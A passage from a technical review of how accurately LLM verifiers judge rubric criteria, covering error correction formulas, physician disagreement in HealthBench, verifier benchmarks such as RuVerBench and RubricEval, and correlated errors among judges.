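Seven criteria per prompt is typical. The part of AdvancedIF that Rao and Callison-Burch used averages 7.44. An average task in *ResearchRubrics* has 26, which lowers the chance of getting every verdict right to about 6%. For a prompt with seven criteria, a verifier would need to be right on 98.5% of criteria to get all seven verdicts right 90% of the time.

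Errors are seldom fully independent, because one confusing response can cause several at once. If all the errors fell on the same tenth of the responses, the other 90% would have only correct verdicts. For a verifier whose errors tend to cluster, the share of responses with only correct verdicts lies between 48% and 90%.

If the verifier judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a response that meets all seven criteria would earn a reward under Meta's all-or-nothing rule only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). A response that fails one criterion would earn a reward about 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁶), because the verifier would have to miss that failure and accept the other six criteria.

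Even that small rate matters when good responses are rare. If one response in five meets every criterion and the rest each fail one, about 31% of the rewards go to faulty responses.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

A verifier's errors also distort benchmark scores. If a model truly meets a share $\theta$ of its criteria, a verifier with sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ will on average report

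$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The selective verifier accepts 95% of met criteria and wrongly accepts 40% of unmet ones, so a true rate of 80% appears as 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for $\theta$, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - (1-q_0)}{q_1 - (1-q_0)} = \frac{0.84 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} = 0.80$$

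The size and direction of the error depend on how good the model is. This verifier overstates the score of any model that truly meets fewer than about 89% of its criteria and understates the score of any model above that. It also narrows the gaps between models. A model with a true rate of 50% would score 67.5%, which would shrink its gap behind the first model from 30 points to 16.5.

The measured gap is 0.55 times the true gap, and 0.55 is also the denominator of the correction. Statisticians call this number *Youden's J*. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. This gives Collot and colleagues a second argument for balanced accuracy, because the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of any true difference between models.

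The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. In the example, the specificity of 60% was estimated from only 20 unmet criteria, so the real value could easily be 50% or 70%. Even with unlimited verdicts on the benchmark, the 95% interval around the corrected 80% would extend about 10 points either way. Using the same 100 human labels directly as a sample of the model's performance, without the verifier, would give an interval of about 8 points either way.

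Lee and colleagues found the same thing with real judges. They tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of responses, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. The correction did remove the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. On an easier benchmark, the same judge was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the labels alone.

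Correction is therefore useful mainly when a developer can reuse the labels, measuring the verifier's error rates once and applying them to many models. This assumes that the error rates are the same for every model, both on criteria that a response meets and on criteria that it doesn't. The share of criteria met can differ between models because the formula accounts for it.

### When the error rates don't carry over

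*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
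|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the mistake. Dividing by a small J magnifies both the difference the correction is meant to recover and any mismatch between the error rates. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use.

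PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, was the only method to find the right direction with any confidence. It starts from the human labels for the model in question and refines the estimate using the judge's verdicts on unlabelled answers, giving those verdicts little weight when the judge is poor. Even so, it estimated Gemma's lead at three times its true size, and its interval did not include the true value.

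Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. A difference suggests that sharing a correction is unsafe, but finding no difference doesn't prove that it is safe. On mathematics questions, where Gemma led by only 0.3 points, the check found no clear difference in J, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. The assumption is harder to rely on when a policy is trained on a verifier's verdicts, because the responses keep changing after the developer has measured the error rates.

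Lee and colleagues' correction also relies on treating the human label as the truth. They assume that any disagreement between people has already been resolved, but on many rubrics it hasn't.

### How much physicians disagree

HealthBench provides the largest set of human verdicts on rubric criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where each case is one response checked against one criterion. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's official grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Scoring one physician's verdicts against another's gives a macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. OpenAI concluded that the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

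The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who gave "met" verdicts at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. A grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44, so GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 shows real skill, though it is far from perfect agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement among physicians. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so replacing or retraining a few strict graders would do almost nothing to reduce it.

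A few bad criteria did not cause most of the disagreement either. The criterion being judged explained 15.8% of the variance in whether a response passed, but at most 6.9% of the variance in whether the physicians disagreed. Medical specialty also made little difference, but the analysis had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they received, so it could have missed an advantage for physicians working in their own field.

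The physician and the criterion don't explain the remaining 81.8% of the variance in verdicts. This remainder combines disagreement about the same case with real differences in whether responses meet a criterion, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case. They interpret it as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases, which overstates the disagreement. The variance between two yes-or-no verdicts on the same case is half the probability that they differ, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement makes up around 60% of the variance, which is still the largest part.

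The most useful finding is about missing information. An earlier panel of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when the conversation left out something they needed to know, which a benchmark's designers can fix by writing fuller prompts. They did not disagree more when the medical question had no clear answer. A criterion such as "says that the evidence is mixed" can be easy to check even if the underlying question is hard. But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with fuller prompts.

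No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies showing atypia, a borderline kind of abnormality, and reached the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, part of their disagreement is random error that more graders could average out, but if they are consistent and hold different standards, more graders would only give a more precise measure of the split.

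### A ceiling on measured agreement

Disagreement between human graders limits the score of even a perfect verifier. In the validation of *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judged the same responses and agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. The reference labels were almost balanced, with 48.2% marked "met".

Suppose that every criterion has a right answer, that both physicians have the same accuracy $a$, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

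$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.756$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.86$, so a verifier that always gave the right answer would match either physician only about 86% of the time. If physicians tend to make the same mistakes, that figure is lower, because some of their agreement comes from shared errors.

The ceiling also makes verifiers look closer in accuracy than they are. Under the same assumptions, a verifier that is wrong on one criterion in ten would still match one physician about 79% of the time, more often than the physicians match each other. A perfect verifier would be ten percentage points more accurate, but its agreement with the physician would be only about seven points higher.

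### What "as good as a physician" can mean

HealthBench's result may mean that GPT-4.1 has reached the limit of the task. If physicians disagree about whether a response explains a risk clearly enough, there may be no correct verdict for a verifier to find. Borgohain and Mariathas take this view and argue that the score of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement in the labels. They found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones. Part of that pattern is built into the calculation, because the study used the same physician verdicts to judge each response's quality.

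The other reading is that noisy labels hide the verifier's mistakes. Two physicians judged most HealthBench cases, and on the 22.5% where they split, any verdict matches exactly one of them. A verifier that agreed with every unanimous verdict would therefore match a randomly chosen physician 77.5% + 11.25% = 88.75% of the time. To do only as well as another physician, at 77.5%, it needs to match about 85% of the unanimous verdicts:

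$$0.775x + 0.1125 = 0.775 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.85$$

A verifier can agree with physicians as well as they agree with one another and still contradict two physicians on about one in seven of the cases where those two agree. A third physician with the same average agreement would do so equally often, so the claim that the verifier matches physicians can be true. But that is a low standard, since few people would want one physician's unchecked first opinion to decide every reward in a training run.

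The evidence better supports the second reading, at least as a reason not to stop at 0.709. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade responses to real medical cases and had two physicians check 292 criteria. The physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.89 with each other, while GPT-4.1, which seems to equal physicians on HealthBench, reached only 0.76. The LiveMedBench criteria come from a physician's specific advice, such as the likely cause of an illness, while many of HealthBench's shared criteria are broader. That probably explains why the physicians agreed more, and the clearer labels then exposed errors that HealthBench's labels could have hidden. However, the sample was small, with two physicians and 50 cases.

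A verifier could match a carefully resolved label more often than one physician matches another, and in *JHealthBench-L* all nine automated graders did. The physicians' 0.89 is therefore not strictly a theoretical upper bound for a grader, although Yan and colleagues call it one.

| Comparison in *JHealthBench-L* | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Physician A with physician B | 0.756 |
| Weakest grader (GPT-6.1-Sol) with resolved labels | 0.795 |
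| Best grader (Qwen3.8-27B) with resolved labels | 0.851 |
| Physician A with resolved labels | 0.858 |
| Physician B with resolved labels | 0.898 |

Hisada and colleagues report that the graders agree with the labels more than the physicians agree with each other, and the first three rows support this. But this comparison favors the graders, because a further review had removed much of the noise from their labels, while the physicians were compared on their first verdicts. When measured against the same resolved labels, both physicians beat every grader. That comparison favors the physicians, because wherever they agreed, their verdict usually became the label.

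Hisada and colleagues also ran English-language graders on 52 of the original HealthBench cases, where the labels gave neither the graders nor the physicians an advantage. The graders agreed with the original physicians slightly less than the physicians agreed with one another, with a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 compared with 0.728.

A fairer design scores each physician against a reference that excludes their own verdicts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each of three physicians with the other two, and a fourth physician decides where those two disagree. It accepts its automated grader if the grader's macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes their average. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, so a grader can meet the second condition because the researchers collected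 too little data.

### Improving the reference labels

Researchers have three common ways to deal with disagreement, and each fixes a different problem.

A majority vote reduces random errors. If three physicians are each right 86% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time, so a perfect verifier's measured agreement would rise from 86% to 94%. Voting doesn't correct errors the graders share, and it hides whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. It also needs at least three graders, but 94% of the HealthBench cases have exactly two.

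Adjudication, in which someone reviews the disagreements and settles them, can work with two physicians. The adjudicator can look up a fact that one physician missed or notice that the criterion is badly worded. Hisada and colleagues found such faults in HealthBench. One rubric gave 7 points for suggesting that a patient skip a dose of an antidepressant and took away 10 for suggesting the same thing without advising the patient to consult a psychiatrist first. Voting would not fix this, because physicians could apply both criteria correctly and still produce a contradictory score.

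An adjudicator who sees only the disagreements can't correct a case that both physicians got wrong. Under the assumptions behind the 86% figure, such cases would make up about 2% of criteria, and more if physicians share misconceptions. Adjudication also produces one label even when two readings of a criterion are equally reasonable. The verifier is then marked wrong for choosing the other reading, and the final labels don't show that the case was open to dispute.

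Reporting results separately for cases where the human graders were unanimous shows whether the verifier makes mistakes that people would agree are mistakes. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 576 pairs of medical answers for which all the clinicians preferred the same answer or all called them equal. The judge's kappa with the clinicians was 0.583, or 0.715 excluding ties. The judge was choosing between two answers rather than giving verdicts on criteria, but the result is easier to interpret than HealthBench's 0.709 because disagreement between the clinicians can't explain the judge's errors.

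Unanimous cases are easier than average, so scoring a verifier only on them would make it look better than it is in ordinary use. Agreement on one question also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. When asked which answer was safer, clinicians agreed with one another at a kappa of only 0.306, and the judge agreed with them at 0.311. The clinicians' verdicts were too inconsistent to show whether the judge was bad at assessing safety, but a developer who reported only the second number might conclude that it was.

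For HealthBench, separate reporting would mean publishing how often GPT-4.1 contradicts unanimous physician verdicts and how often the physicians split. If the model contradicted only 2% of the unanimous verdicts, most of its apparent errors would be in cases that physicians dispute, whereas a rate of 15% would mean it still made many clear mistakes.

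## How accurate current verifiers are

Two benchmarks from 2026 test verifiers on one criterion at a time. The best model reaches a balanced accuracy of about 95% on part of RuVerBench. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score about 56% on the hard half of RubricEval, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the test cases.

### Research reports and coding records

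RuVerBench, which Peng and colleagues published in June 2026, tests verifiers on the long outputs of AI agents. Each of its 2,458 cases pairs an output with one criterion and a human verdict. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases and a record of a coding agent's work in the other 843. These records include every message, tool call and result, and run to as many as 180 turns. Two groups of annotators labelled every case, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.808, and Peng and colleagues rechecked each disagreement to decide the final verdict.

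They tested 18 general models, giving each model one criterion per call. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain.

| Verifier | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (average of two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
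| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The small Qwen3.5-9B comes within seven points of the best model on research reports but trails it by almost 18 on coding records, which are about seven times as long. A developer could reasonably use a small model to check reports, but using one to check coding agents would add many errors. Peng and colleagues ran the closed models in April and May 2026, so the table omits models released since.

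The human average combines two groups with very different scores. On coding records, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, so GPT-5.4 beat the internal group but trailed the hired annotators by more than five points. The humans had an advantage, because their verdict became the reference label wherever the two groups agreed. That makes it impressive that Gemini scored between the two groups on research reports.

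The coding scores depend on a small number of unmet criteria, 145 out of 843. If those are spread evenly across the categories, the two smallest categories have about 16 each, and one more false accept in either would lower a model's overall score by about 0.8 points. A few verdicts could therefore account for GPT-5.4's lead of 2.9 points over Gemini.

The same imbalance makes rejections less reliable than you would expect from the scores. A verifier that was right on 89.4% of both met and unmet criteria would wrongly reject about 74 of the 698 met ones and correctly reject about 130 of the 145 unmet ones, so more than a third of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong.

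All these scores are for well-specified criteria. Besides the ambiguous 6%, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that relied on personal taste or combined several independent conditions. The criterion asking for bold, italic and underlined headers in the list of hikes might have been removed too. Accuracy is likely to be lower on rubrics that haven't been filtered this way.

### Where the errors fall

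When checking research reports, models did best on criteria about format and worst on those about logic and factual content. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. When checking coding records, models did worst on criteria about tool use and compliance with standing rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning and 72.1 on tools. A verifier may have to inspect every relevant call in the record to check a rule about tools, but it can often check a rule about headings quickly.

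In one condensed example, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant's hidden instructions forbid it from revealing secrets or mentioning that rule. The assistant refuses but gives the rule as its reason. The criterion requires it not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, so the correct verdict is "not met". The model grading the response answered "met" because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was a different requirement.

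DeepSeek V4 Pro made a similar mistake with a criterion that required output in Chinese. It accepted English because the user had written in English, applying a sensible convention instead of the stated rule. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite error by adding a requirement that wasn't in the criterion. It rejected a report that described a filter for copied code because the report had not explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard.

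A model's strictness also varies with the task. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding records, where it treated optional conditions as mandatory, but too lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the reverse pattern.

Some of the models' errors may come from missing instructions rather than limited ability. The annotators' guide had a rule against counting a criterion as met merely because they saw no violation. The models received much shorter instructions without this rule. A model that accepted a criterion on that basis would be marked wrong for breaking a rule it had never been given.

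### Cases that other models disputed

RubricEval, which Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *RUBRICEVAL*, covers instruction following. The team started with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked, and nine open models wrote the responses. Because human labels were too expensive at this scale, other models supplied the labels in three steps:

1. Four judges (DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) assessed all the criteria for a response in one call. The team dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
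2. The same judges assessed each disputed criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy half, with their shared verdict as its label.
3. For the remaining cases, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the case went into the hard half. Otherwise, the team dropped it.

This left 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard cases. Even the easy cases include only criteria that the judges initially disagreed on, so they are harder than the criteria in a typical rubric.

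The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent for some of the models that Pan and colleagues tested.

| Verifier | Easy half | Hard half | Role in labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 | none |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 | none |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | – | none |
| o3 | – | 84.8 | decided hard labels |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 | none |
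| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 | decided hard labels |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 | one of the four judges |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 | one of the four judges |

The four models tested on both halves scored between 14 and 28 points lower on the hard half. The exact drops for Qwen3-235B and o3-mini are uncertain because their scores on the hard cases with system instructions are identical to two decimal places, and at least one may be a copying error.

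The low scores partly reflect what Pan and colleagues conclude, that even strong models struggle with hard criteria, but the way the cases were selected also lowers some scores. The four original judges disagreed on every hard case, so at least one was wrong each time, and their average accuracy could not exceed 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 therefore look worse than they would on cases chosen without them. The selection doesn't explain GPT-4o's score, because GPT-4o took no part in the labelling.

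The labels probably favour o3, the top scorer, because it helped decide them. Yet both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often disagreed with the labels when they judged the criteria without reading anyone else's reasons. Reading those reasons must have changed many of their verdicts, unless the models are very inconsistent between runs.

Two annotators checked 160 cases from both halves of RubricEval and agreed with 85.0% of the labels (kappa 0.702). If that rate holds for the whole benchmark, a verifier that always gave the human verdict would score only about 85%. RubricEval can show that GPT-4o handles disputed criteria much worse than Gemini 3 Pro, but it can't measure how close the best models are to human judgement.

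Format checks were among the easiest in RuVerBench's research reports, but Pan and colleagues list them among the hardest in RubricEval, where GPT-4o was right on only 66.8%. RubricEval's selection probably explains this difference too, because four judges seldom disagree on simple format checks, so mostly the difficult ones would have remained.

### Wording, batching and voting

Developers can change how accurate a prompted judge is without training it. Peng and colleagues tested three ways to do this with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. They compared their normal prompt with a flexible one that told the judge to accept equivalent wording and a strict one that required explicit and complete evidence. They also took a majority vote over repeated runs and varied the number of criteria in each call.

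The table shows changes in balanced accuracy on coding records, in points. The models run from strongest to weakest on the full benchmark.

| Model | Flexible prompt | Strict prompt | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −5.6 | +8.5 | −0.1 |
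| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | +2.1 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The strict prompt helped the two weakest models a great deal, but it also lowered the score of Kimi, the strongest of the six, by more than nine points. If the subset has the same balance as the full benchmark, it contains only about 29 unmet coding criteria, and a single verdict could move a score by nearly two points, so the small changes in the table may be noise. The large changes show that wording that helps one model can harm another, so developers should test a prompt with the model they plan to use.

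No prompt changed a score on research reports by more than four points. *Rubricon* also found small effects when it compared its own prompt with the one from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. Its prompt raised GPT-5 mini's kappa with expert graders from 0.549 to 0.581 and made almost no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Batching criteria in one call affected coding records most. Kimi lost 20 points with only two criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. On research reports, the largest loss was 6.5 points, and Qwen3.5-27B gained slightly at every batch size.

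Pan and colleagues also found that judges did better with one criterion per call. On a sample from both halves of RubricEval, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2 when it judged criteria separately and 70.4 when it judged the whole list at once, giving reasons in both cases. But the way they built the easy half exaggerates the difference, because GPT-4.1's separate verdicts helped to set the easy labels, and whole-list judgements had conflicted on every easy case.

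Qwen2.5-32B allows a fairer comparison because it had no part in the labelling. On the hard half, it scored 62.8 when it judged each criterion separately and 57.6 when it judged the whole list at once. Asking for reasons before the verdict made a bigger difference. Without them, the model's separate judgements scored 51.0, about the same as guessing.

A benchmark's result can change depending on whether judges assess checklist items together or separately and whether they give reasons. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same set of responses from one model. When the judges read the whole checklist and gave no reasons, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they judged each item separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

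Voting helps only when the judge is more likely to be right than wrong on a given criterion. If each run is right with probability $p$, the majority of an odd number $k$ of independent runs is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Five votes raise an 80% chance of a correct verdict to 94%, but lower a 30% chance to 16%.

Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from voting came within three to five votes. On coding records, gpt-oss-120b gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the criteria, most of its nine runs gave the wrong verdict, so adding votes made those errors more certain.

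### Checks by teams that needed a verifier

Three other teams each measured a verifier's accuracy because they planned to use it as a judge or a source of rewards. Their checks are smaller or less detailed than the benchmarks but cover other kinds of tasks.

The table shows how closely the four models that the *Rubricon* team tested matched ProfBench's expert graders.

| Verifier, with *Rubricon*'s prompt | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
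|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.802 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.580 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.560 | 0.777 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.785 |

The four models performed almost equally well, so the team gave up little by choosing the cheaper GPT-5 mini. Its verdicts barely changed between runs, but a kappa of 0.581 means that it often disagreed with the experts in the same way each time.

*Rubricon* also had people without the relevant expertise judge 367 of the criteria. They agreed with the experts on only 64.0% (kappa 0.281), compared with 72.5% (kappa 0.455) for GPT-5 mini. For professional work, a developer who replaced the model with non-expert annotators could pay more for worse labels. The model still disagreed with the experts on more than a quarter of these criteria.

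For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on two to six responses to each of 500 everyday prompts and 500 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The graders they tested had an average AUC of 0.811 on the everyday set and 0.768 on the expert set. Because these graders gave only yes-or-no verdicts, their AUC is equal to their balanced accuracy, which was therefore about 81% and 77%.

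These averages are well below the scores of the leading models on RuVerBench, but they include weaker graders and don't show how well the best one did. The graders also received a whole rubric at a time, averaging 10 criteria in the everyday set and 18 in the expert set, which may have made them somewhat less accurate. Rezaei and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini for training as a compromise between accuracy and price.

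The third check comes from a different team from the one that built PointRubric (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, 2026). They rewarded individual steps in a mathematical solution, so their judge had to decide whether the solution met each criterion and which step the criterion applied to. Two of the authors labelled 664 items from 100 solutions written during training. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, matched their verdicts 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.76). When the judge and the human labellers both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

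The same model scored only 72.3 on RuVerBench's coding records. The measures differ, but the difference in task probably explains more of the gap. A typical criterion in the mathematics study is whether the solution expands a product to a particular expression, which a verifier can check directly against a few lines of algebra. The mathematics study also used solutions from ten points in the training run, so they resembled those the verifier would have to reward. However, the published agreement rate combines all ten points, so it can't show whether accuracy fell as the policy changed.

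### Prompted models and trained specialists

It is still unclear whether a trained verifier is more accurate than the best prompted model. Meta's verifier scored an F1 of 0.728, against 0.723 for a prompted o3-mini, but RuVerBench and RubricEval didn't include it because they tested only general models. RubricEval would have been a good place to test it, since almost two thirds of its cases come from AdvancedIF, the benchmark Meta published with the verifier. The small probes that Xie and colleagues trained on PointRubric don't answer the question either, because their scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

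*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for a specialist verifier. It reports that its trained critic judged instruction following more accurately than o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro on four test sets. The critic reads a checklist and gives a reason and a verdict for every item in a single call, so it costs less to run than a judge that needs a separate call for each item.

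Its training labels came from DeepSeek-R1, with several filters to remove mistakes:

- Two other models checked each explanation and whether it supported the verdict. A failure on either count removed the critique, which happened to 11.3% of the data.
- A program measured the relevant text whenever a criterion set a length, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique to fit the result.
- DeepSeek-R1 judged each criterion several times. The majority verdict became the label, and the team dropped criteria on which fewer than 75% of the runs agreed.

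People then inspected 353 of the remaining verdicts and found 96% of them correct. The last filter made the labels more accurate but also removed many of the hardest cases, so the critic trained on fewer of them.

Wen and colleagues then trained the critic on pairs of critiques that differed only where a verdict had been wrong. Suppose the critic judged six of the seven hiking criteria correctly but wrongly accepted the bold headers. The better critique in the pair would keep the six correct sections and replace only the one on headers. Training on this pair focuses on the mistake, whereas Meta's reward gave the verdict on headers the same weight as each of the other six.

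The broadest comparison on human labels is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). It compares two *decision models*, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider (a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B), with three of the cheaper, faster models from major developers. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All five models judged the same 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks.

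The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the two sets with yes-or-no criteria.

| Verifier | Chemistry answers | HealthBench replies |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 77.1 |
| Decider | 80.3 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 79.6 |

The decision models were competitive on HealthBench, but ordinary accuracy is hard to interpret there. Physicians marked 77% of its criteria as met, so if the sample has a similar balance, a verifier that always answered "met" would be about as accurate as most of these models.

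The other seven sets mostly use graded scales, and the Decider had some larger leads on them. On learners' essays, it gave the exact human rating for 47.1% of judgements, compared with 29.8% for Gemini, the best of the three prompted models. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the Decider with a prompted model 27 times across all nine sets. The Decider was clearly more accurate in eight comparisons and clearly less accurate in five, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. Jev was ahead in four and behind in four.

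The difference in cost was much larger. Jev judged all nine sets for about six cents, while Gemini cost about $20, or 325 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same overall conclusions when they gave the prompted models more time to reason or used each developer's more expensive model. For short responses, a decision model can therefore often replace a prompted judge at a small fraction of the price.

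The comparison doesn't show how much the Decider gained from its training, because it leaves out the base model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a prompt alone. That model was the best prompted grader in *JHealthBench-L*, so it may already have been a strong verifier. Testing the base model with several prompts would also show whether better wording could produce the same gain, as the strict prompt did for the older Qwen3.5-27B on coding records.

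None of these comparisons between trained and prompted verifiers covers the records of coding agents. Prompted models vary most on these records, and developers have the most reason to want a cheaper specialized verifier for them, because checking each criterion means reading 49,400 tokens. RuVerBench already has the human labels needed for this comparison.

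## Why different judges make the same mistakes

A developer who doubts a verifier's verdicts can ask a second model to check them. The argument for doing this has three steps:

1. The second judge is usually right.
2. Its errors are independent of the first judge's, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.
3. The two judges will therefore seldom make the same mistake, and a verdict they agree on is very probably correct.

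A test against human labels can confirm that the second judge is accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't make agreement strong evidence. Suppose each judge is wrong on a share $e$ of yes-or-no criteria, and the second judge repeats a share $r$ of the first judge's errors. The chance that an agreed verdict is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{1 - 2e + er}{1 - 2e + 2er}$$

If the errors are independent, $r$ equals $e$. The table shows what happens when both judges are right 90% of the time.

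| First judge's errors that the second repeats | Agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 98.8% |
| 50% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

In the last row, the second judge is as accurate as before, but its agreement makes the first judge's verdict less than one point more reliable.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far models' errors are from being independent. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the reference label. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

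Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

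Some items are harder than others, which would lead any group of judges to make mistakes on the same items. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed on them, but difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure, so people share mistakes too, though apparently less often.

### Judges that return probabilities

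All nine of Kohli's judges were general language models. Rao and Callison-Burch also used their comparison of Jev and the Decider with three language models to test whether judges of a different design make different mistakes. They designed the study around Jev and added the Decider in October 2026, after writing down which findings they would check on it.

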